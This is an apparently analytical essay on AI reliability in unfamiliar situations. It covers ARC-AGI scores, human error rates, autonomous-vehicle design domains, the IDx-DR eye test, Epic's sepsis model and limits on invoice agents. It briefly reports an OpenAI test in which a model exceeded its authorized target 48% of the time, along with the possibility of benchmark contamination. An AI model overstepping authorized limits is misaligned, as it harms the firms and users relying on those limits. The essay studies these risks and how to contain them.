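Once a test is public, developers can train for it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to train for the older tests. Developers have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles that densely cover the kinds in the hidden test. The foundation believes something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the puzzles stored colours as numbers. The model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

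The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for. ARC Prize mentions a competition entrant who found that success on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. But OpenAI knew the format before it released Astra, and ARC Prize had published three preview games as early as July 2025. In Chollet's terms, the hidden games may have been new to the system and its developers, but the type of game was not. Nothing in the published results shows that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the games, though a high score alone cannot rule it out.

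Scores from the autumn of 2026 show how little success in one format can carry over to another. These come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

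Differences between harnesses may explain part of the pattern, but anyone who judged Inkling 2 Small by the two older tests would have badly overestimated it on the third. The top two rows show that several companies can now build models that do well on all three, so Astra's result was not isolated.

Training for a test really does lower the failure rate if developers can cover a whole type of work so densely that few cases remain unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models allow this when the underlying model knows enough about the field and can have its answers checked exactly. Games have such a check built in, but much office work doesn't. For example, a firm may learn only months later that its agent mishandled a dispute with a supplier.

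Mistakes also do little harm in a game, where a player can press a button to find out what it does and restart the level if that goes wrong. An agent that explored a payment system in the same way might send money before it learned the rules. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Failures outside the games

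Bengio and colleagues report evidence for both sides. They found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and many kinds of failure, such as invented facts, had become less likely. They also report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. But their list of documented faults still includes out-of-distribution failure, such as misclassifying images when the lighting or background changes.

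In other, equally mundane examples from the survey, a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task, and irrelevant details in a maths problem could make a model much less accurate. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The survey concludes that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical work requires.

The paper came out in February 2026, before scores jumped on ARC-AGI-3, so its examples describe older models. It also lists faults without showing how common each one is. Its conclusion about critical work is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether anyone can ensure a low failure rate, and better scores on games don't ensure one.

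### Falling rate or moving failures?

Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 costly mistakes in 100,000 invoices, all of different kinds, and the firm fixes every kind. The failure rate has fallen if the agent makes five mistakes in the next 100,000 invoices, all of new kinds, but it hasn't changed if the agent makes another 20. A chart that tracked only the original kinds of mistake would drop to zero in both cases.

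When developers build a test in response to a known failure, a better result is good evidence of progress on that kind of failure but weaker evidence about the next kind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in a test of difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test with an earlier incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in mind.

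The ARC tests have the opposite bias. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version was designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers looked for tasks on which AI would fail, so low scores at launch don't show that it fails equally often at everything new. Outside researchers also have limited access to the hidden games. *Schema* (2026), a September paper on agents in unknown environments, used the 25 public games, which had been available for months.

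Testing a model on a game newer than its training data avoids some of these problems. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in one such game, Slay the Spire 2. But this is only one success, and a sequel may closely resemble the original.

A better test would give an older and a newer model the same random sample of real work, all of it from after both were trained. Random sampling would stop the testers from choosing tasks that suit their argument. Both models need the same cases because people give harder work to better systems, which could keep the number of failures in use constant even as the systems improve. The testers would then count serious failures separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of work. If the newer model did better only on the familiar kinds, its lower overall failure rate would be weak evidence of how it would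 handle unfamiliar situations.

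## The case for judging AI by how people cope with novelty

A firm would learn more from comparing older and newer models if people did the same sample of work. When an AI system doesn't do a job, a person usually does, and people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the invoice agent's expected harm is $2 per invoice and a clerk's is $3. If the firm rejects the agent because it exceeds a $1 limit, and goes back to the clerk, the firm loses an extra dollar per invoice on average.

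The strength of this argument for holding AI to the same threshold as people depends on how often people fail at unfamiliar work and whether mistakes by people and AI do the same amount of harm.

### How often people fail at unfamiliar work

Engineers who run nuclear plants and railways have long needed to estimate human error. In 1985 J. C. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which starts from a basic chance of error for each type of task. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reprints all nine task types, five of which are below.

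| Type of task | Basic chance of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing relatively little skill | 0.02 |
| Completely familiar and highly practised, done by motivated experts with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |

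By these figures, people get the first kind of task wrong more than half the time and the last kind once in 2,500 attempts. Novelty doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two tasks also differ in speed, motivation and the chance to correct mistakes. HEART has a separate estimate for novelty, one of 38 conditions that make errors more likely:

chance of error = basic chance × Π [(*M*ᵢ − 1) × *p*ᵢ + 1]

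*M*ᵢ is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the chance of error, and *p*ᵢ is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. Unfamiliarity with an important but rare or new situation has the largest multiplier, 17. If *p*ᵢ is 0.5 for this condition in a routine task, the chance of error rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 9, or 0.18.

In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers, of which only 180 met their standards for evidence. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including unfamiliarity. This is modest support, because Williams was reviewing his own method and the pair kept a multiplier if they found no new evidence against it.

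Kirwan and colleagues ran a more independent test in the 1990s, in which assessors used HEART and two similar techniques to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors, reports that an average of 72% of the estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate. HEART's figures are therefore good evidence that novelty makes people much less reliable, but only a rough estimate of how much.

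Experts also do worse when a familiar problem arises in an unfamiliar way. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. When the emergencies came as they do in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that training had taught the pilots to recite a response but had given them little practice in recognizing when to use it.

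In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447, a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognized the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had any high-altitude training in handling unreliable speed readings or flying by hand.

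Other Airbus crews had met the same fault and kept control, so the crash shows that trained people can fail badly in unfamiliar situations, but not how often they do. It is also a poor example of people working without machines, because the autopilot had done most of the high-altitude flying and left the pilots with little practice for when it disconnected. An aviation consortium quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warned that pilots sometimes struggle to switch quickly from monitoring very reliable automation to flying by hand.

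### What makes a comparison fair

A machine can fail a test even though it has the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a person or machine does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is what they could do without the limits of that occasion. He recommends putting the same limits on people and machines, or giving each a version of the task that suits them.

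Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier studied images, some of which looked like static, that fooled image classifiers. Given a choice of labels, people could often guess which one the classifier had picked. So some of the errors looked bizarre partly because the classifier had to pick a label and had no option for static that slightly resembled an animal.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite mistake of measuring machines against an inflated picture of human ability, which he calls "anthropofabulation." Researchers can avoid it by giving people the same test instead of assuming they would pass. On ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the average human tester fell well short of a perfect score.

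People and models should also get the same help. Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) re-examines a finding that people were better than language models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting. The original data also suggest that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

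Treating people and AI equally sometimes favours people. A clerk with a puzzling invoice can ring the supplier or ask a colleague, so a test that forbids such calls and questions will underestimate how well clerks handle unfamiliar invoices at work.

Early experiments on novelty found a clear human advantage. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested people and three image classifiers on photographs degraded in twelve ways, such as by adding noise or reducing contrast. As the distortion increased, the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's. Networks trained on one distortion could outperform people on it, but the training helped little with other distortions, even between two types of noise that looked much alike to a person.

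Three years later, in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people on most of the distorted images. Those models had learned from far larger collections of pictures, which may have included blurred and grainy photographs. If so, the distortions were more familiar to them than to the older networks. The better models also still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did.

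Research on language has a similar history. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to turn simple commands into actions. A network that had seen "walk twice" and many similar commands, but "jump" only as a one-word command, usually failed at "jump twice". In 2023 the pair gave 25 people a made-up language in which some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for ways of arranging them. People applied the rules correctly to new combinations about 80% of the time. A small transformer trained on many other invented languages did about as well and made similar mistakes. But on a separate test, it failed when the correct answers were longer than any in its training.

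These experiments show that people can have a real advantage over AI in unfamiliar situations and still lose it within a few years. They also show that general claims such as "people generalize better" are of little use, because the result depends on what the people and the AI systems have each practised. The parity argument requires comparing people with current systems on the job in question.

### Mistakes that people don't expect

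Even if a person and a machine fail equally often, the machine's failures may be worse. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the error radically wrong. For example, an inscrutable pattern in a patient's data might lead an AI to misdiagnose a brain tumour as meningitis.

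Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and an AI that is right about 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the AI's better record is enough to make its answer better justified. People can usually ignore what a colleague's mistakes are like, because they make similar ones themselves. They have no such familiarity with a machine's mistakes, which could be much further from the truth.

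Still, in this example the AI makes ten mistakes to the oncologist's 50. The oncologist would be the safer choice only if the AI's mistakes did more than five times as much harm on average. That could happen if other staff were much better at catching the doctor's mistakes. If they caught 90% of the doctor's mistakes but only 40% of the AI's, they would miss five of the doctor's and six of the AI's. So the objection is largely about the chance of missing a failure, which a hospital could measure by planting known errors of both kinds in practice cases.

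Strange errors are dangerous when they look plausible to people who don't yet know the truth. Anyone would question a picture of a cube labelled "hippopotamus", an example Rathkopf and Heinrichs take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, but meningitis sounds like a sensible diagnosis to a doctor who doesn't know about the tumour.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a ban on models whose answers could ever be more than a set distance from the truth. They point out that no amount of testing could prove a model meets this standard, and that the ban might replace accurate models with less accurate ones that make more ordinary mistakes. They make an important concession to the parity argument by not claiming that avoiding strange errors is always worth a higher error rate.

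A lower death toll can also hide harm to new victims. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects people would reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved, and argues that safety should include separate limits on the risk to vulnerable groups. His example is deliberately extreme. In a milder case, with few new victims and many lives saved, it is less obvious that protecting every group from any increase in risk should take priority.

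### When every copy fails together

Suppose that 1,000 clerks at different firms each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a new kind of invoice fraud. About ten of them will fall for it. Now suppose that the firms instead use 1,000 copies of one agent, which also has a 1% chance of falling for the fraud. If all the copies share the same weakness, there is a 99% chance that none of them falls for it and a 1% chance that they all do.

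The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but an insurer that could easily pay for ten might go bankrupt paying for 1,000. Copies also make poor checks on each other. Two independent clerks would both miss the fraud only once in 10,000 cases, but a second copy with the same weakness would add no protection.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise this problem for fleets of cars that share one computer driver. A power cut that disables traffic lights, an overloaded mobile network or a faulty software update could affect hundreds of cars at once. A forecast based on each car's past record would miss this danger if it assumed the cars fail independently.

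People's failures are not fully independent either. Pilots who learned from the same syllabus may all lack practice in the same emergency, as the investigation of Air France 447 suggests. But people with the same training still respond differently, as Casner's 18 pilots did, and some may respond correctly. Copies of an AI are easier to fix after the first failure, because an engineer can repair them all with one update, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. That helps only if the failures happen slowly enough for someone to act. A firm that has shown one agent to be as reliable as one clerk still needs a separate limit on how much it could lose if every copy failed on the same day.

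### Slowing down and answering for mistakes

People often sense that something is wrong and slow down, which makes their failures less harmful. By HEART's rough estimate, a shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply the chance of error by up to 11, so a clerk who sets a strange invoice aside until the morning may avoid most of the risk. A fair comparison should count such a delay as a success, or at worst a minor drawback, and give an AI system the same credit if it stops.

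But people don't always notice when a situation is unfamiliar. HEART also multiplies the estimated chance of human error by up to 4 when perceived risk doesn't match real risk, and the crew of Air France 447 received repeated warnings without understanding what was happening. Pilots also can't stop mid-flight to work out a problem. People have the greatest advantage over AI where an unfamiliar case looks odd and where, as in much office work, waiting does little harm.

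A different objection is that people can be held responsible. A surgeon who operates carelessly can lose the right to practise, while punishing a program would achieve nothing. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that strange errors also make it harder to blame the engineers, because nobody could have foreseen what the errors would be like. In medicine, one company often builds a model and another adapts it, which makes it even harder to find someone at fault.

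They still blame developers who know that strange errors occur but test poorly or conceal the risk, and victims could receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault. The law can also assign responsibility in advance. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and a company is responsible instead. This answers much of the objection, though some victims may still want to see a guilty person punished. The threat of liability also gives companies a reason to reduce failures, but they can do so only as far as their engineers know how.

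### Which person sets the standard

"As good as a person" can mean very different levels of reliability. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The age of the car, the weather and the driver's experience also matter. Comparing a new robotaxi in sunny weather with an average that includes drunk drivers in old cars on icy roads would make the robotaxi look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen suggest that regulators could leave drunk drivers out of the comparison, but they call this a policy decision, since crash data can't determine whether the standard for a machine should include them.

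Koopman also imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Society accepts 18-year-olds on the road partly because they are a minority and soon improve. A city full of such cars might be more dangerous than today's roads, even though each would match a licensed human. He would use a competent commercial driver as the benchmark for avoiding crashes.

In other work, the best benchmark is whoever would otherwise do the job, if anyone. A hospital with a specialist on duty should compare an AI with that specialist. A remote clinic with nobody to read its scans might reasonably accept a system that is worse than the specialist, provided it is better than no reading.

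Increasingly, the alternative to an AI acting alone is an expert who uses AI, but that isn't always the highest standard. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments predate today's models, but they show that a firm has to test the combination before using it as a benchmark.

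Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The benchmark excludes drunk and reckless drivers but doesn't require a machine to match the best driver in the country. This is a sensible middle position, but it is hard to measure whether a vehicle meets it, because crash records don't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

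A benchmark based on overall results can also hide poor performance in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a clerk and an agent each process 10,000 invoices, ten of them unfamiliar. The clerk makes ten costly mistakes on the familiar invoices and two on the unfamiliar ones, while the agent makes two on the familiar invoices and four on the unfamiliar ones. The agent is the better choice for the whole job, with six mistakes to the clerk's twelve, although it makes twice as many on the unfamiliar invoices. If the firm could identify the ten unfamiliar invoices and give only those to the clerk, the total would fall to four mistakes.

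## The case for keeping AI to familiar conditions

The firm can keep unfamiliar invoices away from the agent by deciding in advance which kinds of invoice the agent may pay. Suppose the firm gives it only invoices in dollars that match a purchase order and come from suppliers the firm has paid before. If this cuts the share of unfamiliar invoices from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000 and nothing else changes, the expected harm falls from $2 per invoice to 10 cents, even though the agent handles unfamiliar invoices no better than before.

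The second premise is that open-world work keeps producing unfamiliar cases. One reply is that nobody has to use AI systems for open-world work, though the premise may be true of it. Work can also be high-stakes without being unfamiliar, so a system that stays in familiar conditions might do high-stakes work alone, such as deciding whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. People who rely on this reply still accept a limit on novel work. They deny only that high stakes are enough to rule out letting AI act alone.

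### Small worlds and stable worlds

The idea that some methods work only in well-understood settings is much older than AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the chances by calculation or from past records, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer that covers 100,000 similar houses against fire mostly faces risk, while a company launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty.

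The statistician Leonard Savage made a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory of rational choice requires a person to consider every available act and its consequences in every possible state of the world. That makes sense in a "small world", where people can list them all beforehand, but in a large world they have to leave some decisions until later. Savage thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess was too complicated for anyone to apply the theory in full.

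In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle and gives chess as an example of a stable world. Flu is less stable, and Google's system for estimating flu cases from web searches missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual season.

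Computers now beat the best chess players even though, as Savage rightly said, nobody can plan through every game. They can win without a complete list of situations because the rules never change and practice games closely resemble real ones. A task's stability may therefore matter more than its simplicity in deciding whether AI can do it alone.

The principle is only a rule of thumb, though. It describes where algorithms work best but not how well they work elsewhere, and language models now do many tasks that nobody has defined precisely. Like Marcus's "far enough", "stable" has no independent measure, so anyone can call a setting stable after an algorithm has succeeded in it.

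Gigerenzer adds that people can make a setting more stable to suit the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own roads. An operator can therefore create familiar conditions as well as choose them.

### How engineers draw the boundary

Engineers draw this boundary by listing the conditions in a system's operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reprints the definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The conditions can include places, times of day, weather, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. For instance, a company might let its cars drive themselves only on mapped streets, in daylight and without snow.

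Listing the conditions is only the start. According to Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers from a programme at the University of York, developers need to do four things:

1. List every condition that could affect safety. If bright sunlight at a low angle blinds the cameras, the list has to cover lighting.
2. Show that the car drives safely within those conditions. If the evidence falls short, narrow them.
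3. Show that the car detects when the conditions no longer hold.
4. Show that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by stopping somewhere with little risk.

The second step lets developers make the car more reliable without waiting for better AI, by restricting the conditions it drives in. The last two steps are harder without a driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers used to leave these limits to human judgement, as when a pilot decides not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has to refuse unsuitable trips itself and respond when conditions change during a trip, such as a sudden downpour despite a sunny forecast.

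UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It includes long lists of prompts to help them think of unusual conditions. They will probably still miss some, so the standard also requires them to track safety metrics after launch and correct new problems.

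Aviation has adopted the same idea. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for one description of the conditions the whole system will operate in and a more detailed one for the part that uses machine learning. Developers use the detailed version to select training data and monitor the data the system receives in service. EASA says good data depends on a "correct and complete definition" of these conditions. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a flight into requirements for a neural network.

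EASA's guidance so far covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves "advanced automation" for later. The agency's first proposed rules on AI have the same scope, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Under this guidance, clear limits on the conditions in which an aircraft system operates are therefore not yet enough for it to act alone.

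### An eye test that works without a doctor

Medicine has gone further by letting AI work alone on one narrow task. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than a mild form of the disease, without a doctor checking the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten US primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The US Food and Drug Administration then authorized it, the agency's first authorization of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

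The trial kept nearly everything about the task fixed:

| Condition | Rule in the trial |
|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 22 or over, with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent loss of vision |
| Camera | One model, taking two standard views of each eye |
| Operators | Practice staff with no experience of photographing eyes and four hours of training |
| Check on the images | Separate software assesses focus, colour, exposure and the area of retina shown |
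| Images that fail the check | Up to three attempts, then drops to widen the pupils and up to three more |
| Images that still fail | The system reports "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis |

The eye drops are a small example of changing conditions to suit the system. Of the 852 patients with a full expert grading, the system gave a result for 96.1% and couldn't use the images of the other 33. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic can't take "insufficient quality" to mean that a patient is disease-free and would have to examine these patients another way.

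Among the other 819, the system detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity (the share of sick patients caught) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthier patients cleared) of 90.7%. The system caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form. The researchers cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the system's 25 missed cases are not a reason to prefer the usual examination.

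The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, although an outside contractor locked the software and blocked the company's access to it and to the results. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in clinics to stricter expert grading, less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment of patients. A developer who had tested the system only on the laboratory images would have overestimated how well it worked even in the conditions it was designed for.

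Later evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how accurate IDx-DR is in everyday use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomized trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. It also describes a test of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England, where it caught 95.7% of cases that needed a referral. These results show that such tests can reach more patients and that other developers can succeed at the same task.

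The company also treated a change of equipment as a change of conditions. When it paired the software with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye and shows less of the retina, it ran a new study at eight practices in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study.

### A sepsis alarm that was tested on the wrong thing

Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model only alerted staff, who still decided what to do, but its history shows that conditions in use can differ from those in testing without users realizing it.

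In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alarm in 18% of all stays. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

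In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the model's lower accuracy by how Epic had defined sepsis, rather than by differences between Michigan's patients and those Epic had used. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Singh's team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after treatment had begun. A boundary that listed only types of patient and ward would not have covered this difference, so it also needs to define what counts as a right answer.

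Later studies give better evidence that the model's performance differs between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital could adjust using its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems.

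Local adjustment probably helped, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. Hospitals still couldn't copy each other's settings, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to raise an alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 74% and 87% of alarms at those levels were false. The researchers advise each institution to run its own tests. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results were published.

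### What a boundary can miss

The most serious objection is that people can only set limits based on features they have thought of. Koopman and Widen argue that machine learning has the same problem, because a system struggles to detect that something matters to safety if its training never captured it. A car might classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic and drive through it. Hawkins recommends checking a new list of conditions against published lists, but says that none of the published lists is presented as complete.

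How much unfamiliar conditions matter depends on how information reaches the system. The eye test IDx-DR receives only four photographs from one model of camera, and an image check catches many of the problems they could have. A self-driving car has no such filter for what it meets on the street. Even so, the eye test can overlook diseases outside its task. Six patients in the trial had a sign of possible glaucoma that the system didn't flag but a specialist might have noticed. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had the disease.

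Conditions that are each on the list can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Twenty road features with two possible values each produce 1,048,576 combinations, and testing every value separately covers very few of them. One robotaxi following a long bus with a pivot in the middle tracked the front half, ignored the back half and hit the bus. Nobody would exclude buses from city driving to prevent this. Restricting AI to listed conditions can make unfamiliar cases less frequent, but many different rare cases may remain within those conditions.

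Conditions also change after testing. A hospital may buy new equipment or a supplier may redesign its invoices, and such changes can be harder to notice once a system works alone. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that autonomous eye tests gain speed and reach by removing the clinician, but lose the clinician's continual feedback. A clinic could recover some of that feedback by sending a random sample of images to a specialist each month, including images from patients the system had cleared.

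Leaving the boundary can cause harm even when the system detects that it has left. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and some cars in the city had stopped where they obstructed emergency crews. Koopman and Widen accept that nobody definitively showed that these incidents injured anyone, but delaying a fire engine is risky. By contrast, a patient whose photographs fail the check can usually see a specialist later. A boundary is therefore more useful in work that can wait.

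A final objection is that the most valuable work may arise in conditions that people don't know how to define in advance. An AI system that only handles routine invoices won't help a firm much when its main supplier collapses. But routine work can be valuable when there is a lot of it and too few people to do it, as with screening people with diabetes for eye disease. The objection is strongest against people who expect AI to take over emergencies or open-ended research while staying in familiar conditions.

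### Boundaries for language agents

People can type anything into a general-purpose language agent, and a company may sell it for almost any task. In this respect it resembles a car at Level 5, the highest level of driving automation. Such a car has an unlimited operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard ISO 34503. Nobody can test a general-purpose agent in all the conditions in which people might use it, so a firm that wants to limit those conditions has to set the limits around a particular job.

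The firm can limit the agent's tasks, tools and permissions. Giving the invoice agent only routine invoices lowers expected harm by reducing the rate of novel cases. Limiting each payment to $1,000 leaves that rate unchanged but reduces the possible loss. With the original figures, that cap would cut expected harm from $2 to at most 20 cents per invoice. The firm would also need a daily limit, since an agent that misunderstood a bill could make 50 payments of $1,000.

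Recent work has focused on written procedures. *SOP-Agent* (2025) describes a system that guides a general-purpose agent with standard operating procedures written in plain language, and tests it on tasks including data cleaning. It argues that hand-programming a fixed workflow is worth the cost only for tasks in high demand, and that procedures change too often for this to work everywhere. If plain-language procedures work well, smaller firms could afford to keep AI within set procedures for less common jobs.

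A written procedure is a weaker boundary than a fixed camera, because it works only if the agent follows it. *GuideBench* (2025) tests how well language agents follow the rules of particular fields, and treats this ability as essential to their reliability. OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks showed that an agent can be very bad at staying within limits. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but may still break limits in some jobs.

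*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes fields look up evidence, justify their actions and defer to people when uncertain. That would help with invoices that satisfy every written rule but are still strange, such as a second bill for the same goods under a new number. A payment limit wouldn't catch the duplicate, but it would cap the firm's loss. The firm should enforce that limit through its bank or payment software, where the agent can't change it. It should use written procedures for decisions that require interpretation, such as whether two invoices are for the same delivery.

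## The case for systems that notice unfamiliar cases and stop or ask

An agent that notices something odd about a duplicate bill can ask a clerk before paying it. If it reliably catches its own unfamiliar cases, it can do little harm even if it stays bad at handling them. The third premise of the case for a ceiling, that nobody catches the costly failures in time, would then no longer hold. At present the agent and its supervisors miss half of the unfamiliar invoices, and the expected harm is $2 per invoice. If they missed only 5%, the expected harm would be 20 cents per invoice.

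This reply accepts that training won't prepare a system for everything. Plaut, who favours it, doubts that constant human supervision is the solution, because there will be too many systems to watch and people may be too slow to check every action. A second AI system could do the watching, but it might fail on unfamiliar cases too. He would rather train agents to recognize when a situation is too unfamiliar to handle alone and ask for help, so that one person could supervise many of them. Researchers call declining to answer or act "abstention". The fallback is what happens next, such as a safe stop or a person taking over.

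### When a system should ask

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, studied when such a machine should refuse to guess. Under Chow's rule, a system should act only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of abstaining:

(1 − *c*) × *L* < *a*

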